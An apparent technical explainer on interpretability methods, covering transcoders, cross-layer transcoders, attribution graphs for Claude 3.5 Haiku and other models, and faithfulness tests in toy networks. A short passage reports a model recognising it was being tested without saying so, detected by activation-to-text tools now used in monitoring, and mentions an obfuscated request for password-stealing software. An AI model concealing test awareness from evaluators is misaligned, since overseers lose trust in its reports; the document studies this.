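An SAE has the same architecture as a transcoder, but it is trained to reconstruct its own input, x, so its encoder and decoder are on the same side of the MLP layer. A transcoder's encoder takes the layer's input and its decoder approximates the layer's output, so every feature spans the layer.

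### Separating the fixed part of a connection

Take feature i in one layer's transcoder and feature k in a later layer's. Feature i adds its activation times its decoder, z_i d_i, to the stream. Feature k reads the stream along its encoder e_k. The direct contribution of i to k at that token position is therefore

contribution = z_i(x) × (d_i · e_k)

The activation z_i(x) depends on the input, but the dot product d_i · e_k is input-invariant. It depends only on the transcoders' weights, so a researcher can calculate it without running the model.

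The slope between SAE features on either side of an MLP layer can't be split this way, because each neuron in the sum has its own input-dependent factor. The transcoder formula has no such sum because no neurons lie between the two features. The remaining nonlinearity acts inside feature i, where it helps set the single number z_i. Each pair of features therefore needs one fixed number instead of the 3,072 terms in the slope formula.

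In a model with plain MLP layers, such as GPT-2, a neuron's direct contribution to a later neuron is also its activation times a fixed dot product, between its output weights and the later neuron's input weights, so this split isn't unique to transcoders. A transcoder adds units that are sparser and, ideally, easier to interpret. It makes a bigger difference for gated neurons. Each gated neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream, so one fixed number can't describe an earlier unit's effect on that product.

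### Finding the tokens that activate a feature

The stream begins as the vector for a token, so the same calculation can connect a feature to the vocabulary. Dunefsky and colleagues take the dot product of the feature's encoder with the embedding of every token. They call the resulting list of scores the feature's de-embedding:

de-embedding score of token v = (embedding of v) · e_k

For one feature, the highest-scoring tokens are typical of surnames, so a researcher can guess that it responds to surnames before reading any sentence in which it is active. Patching one sentence about a Polish footballer could not provide this kind of evidence. If the highest-scoring tokens come from surnames of many countries, the feature probably isn't specific to Polish ones.

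The list covers only the direct path from a token's embedding to the feature, so it is most informative in the first MLP layer. A feature in a later layer gets much of its input from earlier attention and MLP layers. For such a feature, researchers can find the earlier transcoder features with the largest fixed connections to it and de-embed those. This gives a hypothesis about what could activate the later feature, which they need to check on real text.

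### Where the factorisation stops

The formula gives feature i's contribution to the total input of feature k, but feature k is active only if that total is above its threshold. Suppose the fixed dot product is 0.5, feature k has a constant of −1 and nothing else contributes. If feature i's activation is 4, it contributes 2, and feature k's activation is 1. If feature i's activation is 1, it contributes 0.5, the total is −0.5 and feature k is off. The dot product is the same in both cases, but the connection affects the model's output only in the first. Dunefsky and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the later feature is active. Ameisen and colleagues place the same condition on their graphs, where the edges into a feature sum to its activity only up to its threshold.

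Normalisation also depends on the input, since the same contribution counts for less when the residual stream is large. Dunefsky and colleagues treat the divisor as a constant. This matters little when comparing contributions on one prompt, because every contribution to feature k at that position has the same divisor, so the simplification changes their sizes but not their signs or order. Comparing contributions between prompts requires the actual divisors.

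When a contribution passes through an attention head, the method also multiplies it by the attention weight, which it takes as given. In the greater-than task, a transcoder can therefore show what the start year's features do once they reach the end of the prompt, but not why the heads attended to the year.

Routes through later MLP layers are harder to summarise. If feature i acts on feature k through an intermediate feature m, a small change in i reaches k by this route only while m is active. The change in k is then proportional to the fixed product (d_i · e_m)(d_m · e_k). Because m is active on some inputs and not others, no fixed number describes the total effect of i on k, and a researcher has to follow the path one feature at a time on each input. Greater-than needs several such steps, as the large indirect effects of MLP layers 8 and 9 show.

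The fixed numbers also describe the transcoder, but they may not describe the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski find that most transcoder features that don't match a neuron fail to reappear when the transcoder is trained with a different random seed, so their weights can't all describe the original layer.

### Transcoder features against SAEs and neurons

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on how few features were active at a time and how well the model still predicted text. To compare interpretability, the researchers examined 50 features of each kind from layer 15 of Pythia-410M and judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable.

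With samples this small, a gap of three could easily arise by chance, so the two methods seem about equal. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite later work in which transcoders scored higher than SAEs on automated tests. Even if the two were only equally interpretable, transcoders would be better for circuit analysis because they also give the fixed connections. But none of these comparisons tests whether the transcoder computes its output by the same steps as the MLP layer.

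Dunefsky and colleagues then returned to the greater-than task and traced a prompt backwards through transcoder features. The trace led to features in MLP layer 10, and from there through the layer-9 head to features for the start year. This agrees with the outline that Hanna and colleagues found by path patching, though the transcoder divides the MLP layer into different units.

Hanna and colleagues left open the question of what activates the layer's units, and the factorisation can help answer it. A researcher can read from the weights which start years excite a feature through the layer-9 head and which end years the feature promotes. For example, a feature that is excited by start years in the 30s and promotes years from 40 onwards would supply part of the comparison. Path patching showed that certain neurons matter on these prompts but gave no comparable account of their inputs.

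To compare features with neurons, Dunefsky and colleagues removed all but the most important units in MLP layer 10. When they kept few units, transcoder features preserved more of the probability difference than the same number of neurons. This advantage can't last as the number grows, because all 3,072 neurons reproduce the layer exactly, while the full set of transcoder features still leaves some reconstruction error. The comparison also doesn't account for the size of the dictionary the features come from.

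### A cross-layer transcoder on the same task

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, applies a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features can write to the outputs of later MLP layers as well as their own. Goodfire trained the CLT on 100 million tokens of text. It has 49,152 features in each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, or 589,824 in total, of which about 79 are active at a time. When the CLT replaced the MLP layers, the most likely next token matched the original model's 59% of the time.

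Goodfire chose features from a single prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". For each of the ten most likely answers, they took the 16 features that contributed most. They then ran about 100 prompts with different start years and recorded how much each feature raised or lowered each end year. These are some of the features they describe:

| Start years on which the feature contributes | End years it promotes |
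|---|---|
| Almost all | Above about 12, most strongly above 60 |
| Almost all | Above about 15 |
| 06 to 14 | About 10 to 30 |
| 11 only | Around 11 |
| Below 27 | Low years |
| Odd years | Even years |

The feature in the top row contributes the most to the answer 18. It promotes large years largely regardless of the start year, so it promotes 62 even when the war began in 1790. The three neurons that Goodfire reproduces from Hanna and colleagues depend much more on the start year. Other features in the table work only in a narrow range, and Goodfire compares them to special-case lookups.

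In ordinary text, the feature that promotes even years responds most strongly just before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as at the "and" in "pros and cons". Goodfire interprets it as an abstract feature for opposites, including odd and even numbers. This interpretation relies on examples of when the feature is active, and Goodfire reports no intervention on the feature.

The feature that promotes large years also looks different in ordinary text. It tends to respond to the larger years in passages full of dates, which suggests that it does depend on earlier numbers. Goodfire says the reason for this mismatch is unclear, but speculates that measuring each feature's effect on the logits in isolation misses how features interact. Goodfire also cautions that Hanna and colleagues' method may not transfer to a CLT, where one feature adds several vectors to the residual stream, and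 that choosing features from one prompt may have included some that have little to do with the task.

The point about isolated features seems right, and it applies to neurons too. Goodfire adds up all the vectors a feature writes, and the sum always points in the same direction. Each feature can therefore promote only one pattern of years, at varying strength, like a neuron. If a feature promotes 62 and is active when the start year is 90, it will promote a wrong answer, and other features have to correct it. Neuron P did the same in the two-neuron example, and the two neurons' combined output still had the right cutoff.

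The contrast with the original neurons is also weaker than the three examples suggest, since many of the other important neurons were fairly constant across start years. The choice of prompt probably adds to the contrast. Of the 100 two-digit years, 88 are later than 11, so a feature that promotes large years indiscriminately is very useful for a war that began in 1711 but would be much less useful for one that began in 1780. Hanna and colleagues, however, ranked neurons by their effect over all start years, which favours neurons that help to move the cutoff.

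It is also possible that the CLT does the comparison differently from GPT-2, because a replacement can give accurate outputs by different steps. The 59% agreement neither supports this nor rules it out, partly because Goodfire added the CLT's reconstruction errors back in for this analysis. This makes the outputs match GPT-2's exactly on each prompt, but some of the dependence on the start year could be in the error terms, which have no interpretation. Goodfire suggests combining feature scores from many prompts. Adding up the effects of the features chosen that way, as Hanna and colleagues did for their top neurons, would show whether the features move the cutoff or the error terms do.

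## Graphs for one prompt and weights for all prompts

Goodfire's cross-layer transcoder (CLT) follows a design that Ameisen and colleagues used at the AI company Anthropic. They trained CLTs for an 18-layer research model called 18L and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. Haiku can name the capital of the state containing Dallas, which is a good test of whether the method can explain one answer to one prompt. Haiku can also add two-digit numbers, and there are only 10,000 such prompts, so researchers can check whether a connection between features holds on all of them.

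### A transcoder that writes to many layers

A CLT has a set of features for every MLP layer. Each feature reads the residual stream at its own layer through one encoder, and has a separate decoder for that layer's output and for the output of every later layer:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_dec,k→ℓ a_k

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream entering layer ℓ, a_ℓ is the list of feature activations there, and ŷ_ℓ is the CLT's imitation of the MLP layer's real output, y_ℓ. JumpReLU outputs zero below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. The training loss is

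loss = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_i tanh(c ‖d_i‖ a_i)

where d_i is all of feature i's decoders joined into one long vector, and λ and c are constants. The tanh function levels off at 1, so once a feature is strongly active, activating it further costs almost nothing. The penalty therefore comes closer to counting active features than the penalty on total activation in Dunefsky and colleagues' transcoders.

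Writing to many layers shortens the paths a researcher has to follow. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, and normalisation then shrinks everything in it, so the model has to keep amplifying information used in later layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, one per layer, produce a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT represents that whole path with features in layer 1, although the original model may take the steps that the CLT skips. In two graphs of a capital-city analogy, the average path from prompt to answer had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with ordinary transcoders.

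The largest CLT for 18L has 10 million features, of which about 88 are active on a typical token. Haiku's has 30 million, with about 235 active. Training CLTs takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,844 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip.

In their simplest test, they replaced all of 18L's MLP layers with its largest CLT and compared the most likely next token before and after. The two matched on 50% of prompts. They used only prompts on which 18L predicts the right token with less than 80% confidence. This removes the easy cases, so the result isn't directly comparable with Goodfire's 59% for GPT-2 small. Errors also build up, because each layer of the CLT reads a residual stream that earlier errors have changed.

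### Fitting the replacement to one prompt

A replacement model that often predicts a different word from the original can't explain a particular answer very well. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model and save its attention weights, the divisors in its normalisation steps, and the difference between each MLP layer's output and the CLT's approximation of it. They then run the CLT with the saved attention weights and divisors held fixed, and add the saved differences as constant error terms.

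The error terms guarantee that the local replacement model's activations and logits match the original's exactly, so the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way. Suppose an MLP layer outputs 10 in some direction and the CLT outputs 8, so the error term is 2. If a researcher removes a feature that supplied 3 of the 8, the local replacement outputs 7, because the error term stays at 2. The original layer would recompute its whole output after the same change, and might give 7, 9 or something else.

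With attention and normalisation fixed, the only nonlinearity left is the threshold inside each feature. The influence of an active feature s on the total input of a later feature t is therefore

edge weight = a_s × w_st

The first factor is the activation of s. The second is a virtual weight, which is how much each unit of that activation adds to the total input of t, summed over every route from the decoders of s to the encoder of t, along the residual stream or through attention heads. The graph also has nodes for the input tokens, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. The edges into a feature add up to its total input. If a Texas feature receives +6 from Dallas features, +2 from features for the word "state" and −1 from error terms, its total input is 7.

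Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They ignore the signs of the edges, scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1, and multiply the results along every path to the output. If Texas features supply 60% of the input to a "say Austin" feature, and Dallas features supply half the input to the Texas features, this path gives Dallas an influence of 0.3 on "say Austin". By default, they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the total influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. Because the method ignores signs, two large inputs that cancel each other out will both look influential.

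A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, many with similar roles. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", but no single feature was active on all twelve. They therefore grouped related features by hand and drew the connections between groups. They also tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

### From Dallas to Austin

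*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used these graphs to study Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Haiku could work out that the state is Texas and then find its capital, or it could have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin.

In the graph, Dallas features promote Texas features. Features for the word "capital" promote a group that Lindsey and colleagues label "say a capital". The Texas and "say a capital" features then both promote "say Austin" features, which raise the answer's logit. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku does take two steps, but that a shortcut operates alongside them.

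They tested this by intervening on the original model. They named and grouped the features before measuring any effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results. When they inhibited the Dallas group, the Texas and "say Austin" features became less active, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the "capital" group, "say a capital" became less active and Texas hardly changed. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model gave an answer that wasn't a capital.

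They also tried to make Haiku give a specific wrong answer. They ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found the features for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than the inhibition results, because many kinds of damage could stop a model from saying "Austin", but few would make it name the capital of the state they had substituted.

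When Lindsey and colleagues swapped in places that weren't US states, they needed larger activations to change the answer. Ameisen and colleagues often set an added feature well above its usual activation. These interventions may put the model in a state that never occurs on ordinary text, which was also a concern with patches in the factual-recall experiments.

The graph for recall of a single fact was less clear. Ameisen and colleagues traced how 18L completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a prompt that Nanda and colleagues had studied in Pythia. One path leads from "plays" and "sport" to sports in general. Another leads from Jordan to basketball and away from football. Inhibiting either the sport features or the Jordan features had a large effect on the answer and a smaller effect on the other group, as we would expect if the paths run in parallel. But the Jordan features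 include some for "Michael", some for other celebrities, and one that responds more strongly to "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. The graph shows more clearly what the model does with the athlete's identity than how it looks the athlete up.

### How much the interventions confirm

CLT features are awkward to intervene on because each one writes to several layers. For example, a feature might add 1 to the outputs of layers 2 and 3. In the original model, layer 3 may add its 1 only because layer 2 added 1 first. If we add 1 at both layers, layer 3 will still add its own 1 in response to the change in layer 2, so its output will increase by 2.

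Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by calculating the changed MLP outputs in advance for a chosen range of layers. They hold the outputs at those values and let the model recompute only what comes after the range. This prevents double counting, but it also makes some of the graph's predictions almost certain to come true. Suppose the graph shows that A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes the answer. Inhibiting A will almost automatically reduce B, because the connection between them is linear once attention is fixed. The effects on C and on the answer are the informative results. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the model's output as the most important evidence.

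The researchers also choose how strongly to intervene and over which layers. Setting a feature to zero often changes the output too little, so they set it to a negative multiple of its original value. They usually try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect. Successful tests are therefore much better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size.

Two broader checks don't depend on a chosen example. In the first, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph over 20 prompts and measured how much each later feature changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence scores was 0.72. This is good evidence that the graphs usually rank influences sensibly, although some of the agreement is probably automatic for the reason just described. The comparison also ignores signs, so it doesn't test whether the graph distinguishes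 excitation from inhibition.

For the other check, they made the same change in 18L and in its local replacement model, and compared how the two models' internal states responded. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two changes of equal size with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalised squared error of 0.4, so the replacement's internal state was changing by roughly the right amount, but in a direction about 37 degrees off.

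The differences grew considerably over later layers. The sizes of the changes became much less accurate than their directions. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the replacement doesn't recompute its normalisation. Larger CLTs imitate the MLP outputs more accurately, but they were slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, so imitating a layer's outputs better evidently doesn't guarantee a better account of its steps.

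The replacement is least reliable on paths that run through many layers, such as Dallas to Texas to Austin. A researcher therefore can't confirm such a path by experimenting on the replacement alone, and has to intervene on the original model. This is more important for Haiku, because its CLT has a reconstruction error of about 22%, compared with about 12% for 18L, and the comparison of internal states used only 18L.

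### What the graphs leave out

Error terms have no incoming edges, so a path traced back from the output stops when it reaches one. For one prompt about how to contact patent examiners, features carried 61% of the total influence from the input tokens to the output, and the other 39% started at error terms. With a separate transcoder for each layer, features carried 37%.

Error terms can hide the whole explanation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what had activated the refusal features. The CLT probably handled this prompt badly because it looks so unlike ordinary text. Unusual prompts like this one are often the ones researchers most want to explain.

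Other causes are missing because the graph includes only active features. In Haiku, features for familiar people or things suppress "can't answer" features. When someone asks about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are off, so they don't appear in the graph, although the model answers partly because they are off. Ameisen and colleagues found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about the unknown name "Michael Batkin". This worked because they already had an idea of what to compare. Without that idea, a researcher would have to search through tens of millions of inactive features.

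Fixing the attention weights also hides what caused those weights. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)". It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because the model uses that information to set its attention weights. Their interventions also hold attention fixed, so those tests can't reveal the omission.

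Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present the published cases as successes and caution that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The Dallas result is therefore good evidence that Haiku can reason in two steps, but it doesn't show how often the method would explain a new prompt.

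### Tracing the Dallas question through neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* repeats the Dallas case in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without a transcoder. Arora and colleagues wrote 50 questions about state capitals and scored the neurons with RelP, using the sum of the five highest logits as their metric. They excluded 12 neurons by hand and kept the others that contributed at least 0.5% of the sum. A neuron that lowers those logits can't reach this threshold, so the circuit leaves out much of the inhibition, as the Haiku graphs do for a different reason.

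On the Dallas question, 257 neurons remained. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions were particularly meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups that Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku. Finding the same steps in another company's model with different units is encouraging, but Arora and colleagues knew which groups to look for, and their diagram leaves out the other 234 neurons. Some of the labels are also imprecise. One of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one of the three in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un".

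They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4, which changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". For example, suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states, much as inhibiting the Dallas features did in Haiku. Because they selected one factor for each group, these results are also better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size. The top answer may not have changed for the "state" group because those neurons contribute little, or because other neurons compensate for them.

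Arora and colleagues tested the highest-scoring "say a capital" neuron, which is in layer 23, on all 50 questions. They multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2. On most of the questions, this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". A single neuron therefore has a fairly consistent role in the step from a state to its capital.

These results add to the case for tracing neurons directly. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also argues that neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. But CLT features, unlike Llama's gated neurons, have fixed weights between them, which at least makes it possible to look for a circuit that holds on every prompt.

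### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues began with the single prompt "calc: 36+59=", which Haiku completes correctly. The graph for this prompt has several parallel paths. In one, a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" promotes features for sums ending in 5. Others use the numbers' approximate sizes to promote sums in the low 90s, and together the paths favour 95.

Features like "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" act as entries in a lookup table. They are necessary for the same reason that separate scores for first names and surnames can't represent every athlete's sport. If a feature reads the two numbers directly, its inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 have the same total as its inputs for 1+3 and 2+4. If it is active for the first two sums, it must also be active for at least one of the others, so it can't represent "the sum is 5" without an intermediate step that detects particular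 pairs.

The interventions largely agreed with the graph. Inhibiting the feature for a number ending in 6 suppressed the rest of the last-digit path and left most of the path for approximate size intact. The model then answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9+9. Inhibiting the feature for a number ending in 9 instead gave 91, so the model does not simply double the remaining last digit, since 6+6 ends in 2. The paths are separate, but the exact answer after an intervention is harder to predict.

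### Weights that hold on every prompt

To find out whether the same circuit handles other sums, we need the part of each connection that doesn't depend on the prompt. The virtual weight w_st in a graph includes routes through attention heads, which change with the attention weights. Along the residual stream alone, and leaving aside normalisation, the connection has a fixed virtual weight:

V_st = (sum of the decoders of s that write before t) · e_t

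where e_t is the encoder of t. This is the same dot product that Dunefsky and colleagues used, except that a CLT feature has several decoders to add up. A researcher could in principle calculate V_st for every pair of features and obtain a complete wiring diagram of the CLT.

Most of this diagram would be useless because of interference. Millions of features share the residual stream in superposition, so almost every pair has a nonzero weight. Ten million features form nearly 50 trillion pairs, and if the overlaps were random, the largest would be more than seven times the typical size. For example, a feature for Basque place names might have a large weight onto a feature for the end of a loop in code, but that weight has no effect if the two are never active on the same text.

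Ameisen and colleagues saw this in 18L when they listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes names of games. Many of the connected features had no clear relation to games. The researchers then sampled 1,000 features and checked whether the two features in each of their connections were ever active at once in about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest one in a million weights, a significant proportion of the positive ones connected features that were never active at once. Some of these connections may matter on text outside the sample, but interference is the most likely explanation for many of them.

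### Correcting for interference

Their correction is called target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA. It multiplies each virtual weight by a measure of how active s is when t is active:

TWERA = V_st × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

E stands for the average over a large sample of text. The fraction is the average activation of s, counting each token in proportion to the activation of t. Here are three possible connections into a feature t:

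| Behaviour of s | Virtual weight | Average activation of s when t is active | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active at strength 5 whenever t is active | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Never active on the same text as t | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Switches t off whenever s is active | −3 | 0 | 0 |

The correction removes the large weight that never has any effect, as intended. When Ameisen and colleagues ranked the games feature's connections by TWERA, many more of the top connections made sense. One of these, to a feature for ultimate frisbee, had also ranked highly before the correction.

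The correction also gives a score of 0 to the feature that switches t off, even though that connection is very important. Haiku's suppression of "can't answer" is one such connection, so the graphs omit it by default and TWERA would tend to as well. Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small virtual weights had large TWERA scores because the features were so often active together. The ranking can therefore reflect which features occur in the same text more than how the CLT connects them.

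TWERA isn't strictly input-invariant either. It is an average over inputs, so a sample of legal documents would give different scores from a sample of computer code. Dunefsky and colleagues wanted fixed weights partly to avoid averaging.

### Keeping only the arithmetic features

For addition, Ameisen and colleagues could leave the virtual weights unchanged and reduce the number of features. They ran all 10,000 prompts from 0+0 to 99+99 and kept the features that were active on at least 10 of them. Their map for 18L has 2,931 features that are prominent on these prompts. That leaves at most about 4.3 million feature pairs, roughly one ten-millionth of the original number. The restriction removes features for Basque place names and computer code, along with their accidental connections to arithmetic.

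The remaining connections are also easier to check. A grid with the first number along one side and the second along the other can show a feature's activity on all 10,000 sums. A feature for sums near 50 appears as a diagonal band, and one for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 appears as regularly spaced points. A researcher can compare the grids of two connected features to judge whether the weight between them makes sense.

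Most of the weights made sense. Features for individual numbers connect to lookup features, which connect to features for the sum. For instance, a feature that promotes numbers ending in 5 receives input from the "6 plus 9" and "7 plus 8" lookup features. The circuit for 36+59 is therefore one case of a more general arrangement. Hardly any feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers, so the model seems to combine many partial rules instead of following one procedure. Ameisen and colleagues note that Nikankin and colleagues had reached a similar view by studying neurons.

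This is the clearest input-invariant circuit in their work, but the weights leave out the attention heads that bring the two numbers together. The weights also belong to the CLT, which may not add in exactly the same way as the model. The interventions tested only a few of the connections.

The arithmetic analysis would be difficult to repeat for most other behaviours, because nobody can list every request that a model ought to refuse, or plot a refusal feature on a grid. Even the arithmetic features were easy to mislabel. Ameisen and colleagues at first took a "6 plus 9" feature for a general feature for sums ending in 5, based on examples of ordinary text, and only the grid revealed the mistake. They found some readable weights elsewhere, such as connections from features for specific kinds of harm to a general feature for harmful requests, but they mostly found the connections that apply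 across prompts hard to understand.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Ameisen and colleagues describe the ultimate goal of circuit research as interpretable units joined by interpretable connections that hold on every input, and they acknowledge that their graphs fall short of it. Anthropic's interpretability team has since made this goal less central to its work. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey explains that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term attempt to understand models fully by breaking them into components and describing how the components interact. A complete account has proved difficult to achieve, and over the past year the team has moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months.

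There were other reasons besides the difficulty. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their writing may reveal less about why they act. Anthropic has also had to investigate serious incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets, in which it needed to know why a model had acted as it did. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., December 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

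Researchers have made more progress by translating a model's activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions helped to reveal cases where the model had recognised a test without mentioning it. Anthropic now bases some of its monitoring on tools of this kind, though Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. They can help an investigator find out what a vector represents, but they don't trace how the MLP layers computed it.

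## Two toy networks where the replacement computes differently

Nobody has an independent record of how Haiku adds two numbers, so researchers can only spot-check the circuits a transcoder suggests. They can check the circuits fully in a small network whose algorithm is known. Olah and a group led by Georg Lange each trained a replacement for such a network. Both replacements gave accurate outputs on their training data, but used steps that the original doesn't take.

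A replacement is mechanistically faithful if it takes the same steps as the original. Olah thinks researchers underestimated this requirement when they moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE's description of an activation vector can be useful regardless of how the vector was produced, but a transcoder's account of a layer can be wrong even if all its outputs are right.

### A feature for a point the network never memorised

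Olah's network takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, using two neurons per number:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

Each neuron takes at most one number as input. Olah first trained a transcoder on data where each x_i was either 0 or a random number between −1 and 1. The transcoder recovered these neurons almost exactly.

Olah then added one repeated point to the data, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that contributes

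p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

to the output, where λ and b are constants. Suppose λ = 1 and b = 2. On the repeated point, p·x is 3, so the feature's activation is 1 and it writes (1, 1, 1), which is the right answer. If only x₁ is nonzero, p·x is at most 1 and the feature stays off. Olah calls this a datapoint feature.

The transcoder's features for the first three numbers also changed so that they were off at p. For example, a feature that computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃) still returns x₁ when x₁ is positive and x₂ and x₃ are 0, but it returns 0 at p.

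The sparsity penalty favors this arrangement because the original solution needs three active features at p, and one datapoint feature can replace them. Olah found that datapoint features form only when a point is repeated and there is a sparsity penalty, and that how strongly they form depends on the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the penalty. To measure them, Olah projects what a feature writes at p onto the direction of p, then subtracts the largest amount it writes to any one of the three numbers. A feature that writes (1, 1, 1) scores √3 − 1, or about 0.73. A feature that writes (1, 0, 0) scores 0, because negative results count as 0.

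A datapoint feature would be correct if the original network had memorised p. Language models probably memorise some of their training text, so finding such a feature in a real transcoder doesn't show whether the model or the transcoder memorised the datapoint.

### What the slopes show

With the example weights above, the original and the transcoder respond differently as soon as x₁ moves away from 1:

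| First three inputs | Original output | Transcoder output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1.1, 1, 1) | (1.1, 1, 1) | (1.1, 1.1, 1.1) |
| (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |

Comparing outputs at p can't reveal the error, however many times p appears in the test data, but comparing Jacobians at p can. In the original, x₁ affects only y₁, so the slopes from the first three inputs to the first three outputs are 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. In the transcoder, all nine slopes are 1, which would mean that y₁ depends on x₂ and x₃.

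Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the training loss:

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

At p, six slopes are wrong by 1, so the penalty is 6 even though the output error is 0. A real layer has too many slopes to compare directly: a residual stream of 768 dimensions gives almost 590,000 per token. Olah instead multiplies both Jacobians by a random vector v and compares the results:

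K ‖J_MLP v − J_TC v‖²

This compares how the two layers respond to a tiny change in the direction v. With the right constant K, its average over many random directions equals the full penalty, and each comparison takes little compute with backpropagation.

Jacobian matching removed the datapoint feature from the toy transcoder, although the ordinary features for the first three numbers remained slightly altered. A transcoder can also exploit the training objective by changing its slopes without changing its outputs much. For example, a feature that computes ReLU(10x − 9.99) has an activation of only 0.01 at x = 1 but a slope of 10. A penalty on total activation barely penalizes this feature. The tanh penalty discourages such features more because it comes closer to counting active features.

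In a real model, a perfect match may not be desirable. A transcoder that matched every slope would have to use some of its features to reproduce the weak channels that superposition adds to the Jacobian, and Olah considers those channels irrelevant to the computation.

Matching the MLP layer's Jacobian exactly may not be possible either. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues point out in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* that the rank of a transcoder's Jacobian can't exceed the number of active features. A transcoder with 50 active features therefore passes small changes along at most 50 independent channels, while the MLP layer may use many more. In their tests on an 18-layer model, larger transcoders appeared to match the Jacobian less well than smaller ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski make similar comparisons for transcoders trained on Gemma. A mismatch in a language model could come from harmless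 interference or from a false mechanism like the datapoint feature, and a single similarity score doesn't separate the two.

Olah presents the note as preliminary, with low confidence throughout, and its network does not process language. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) use a test closer to a real model. They trained a 5-layer language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time. Each layer's output is then a sum of eight known vectors, which a transcoder should recover.

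A transcoder for the middle layer had the same width and number of active units as the layer itself, and its normalised output error was only 0.01. But the average cosine similarity between each neuron's output vector and the most similar one in the transcoder was 0.709, an angle of about 45 degrees. An SAE trained on the same layer's output did worse, at 0.465. The average counts every neuron equally, so it may understate how well the transcoder matches the neurons that are active most often. Even so, the transcoder's units differed greatly from the layer's neurons despite the 1% error.

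### Turning two steps into one

Olah expects a limit to how far a transcoder's computation can diverge from the model's, because each transcoder has to reproduce a real layer's output using a single nonlinear step. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to hold the same data in memory after every step would probably be using the same algorithm.

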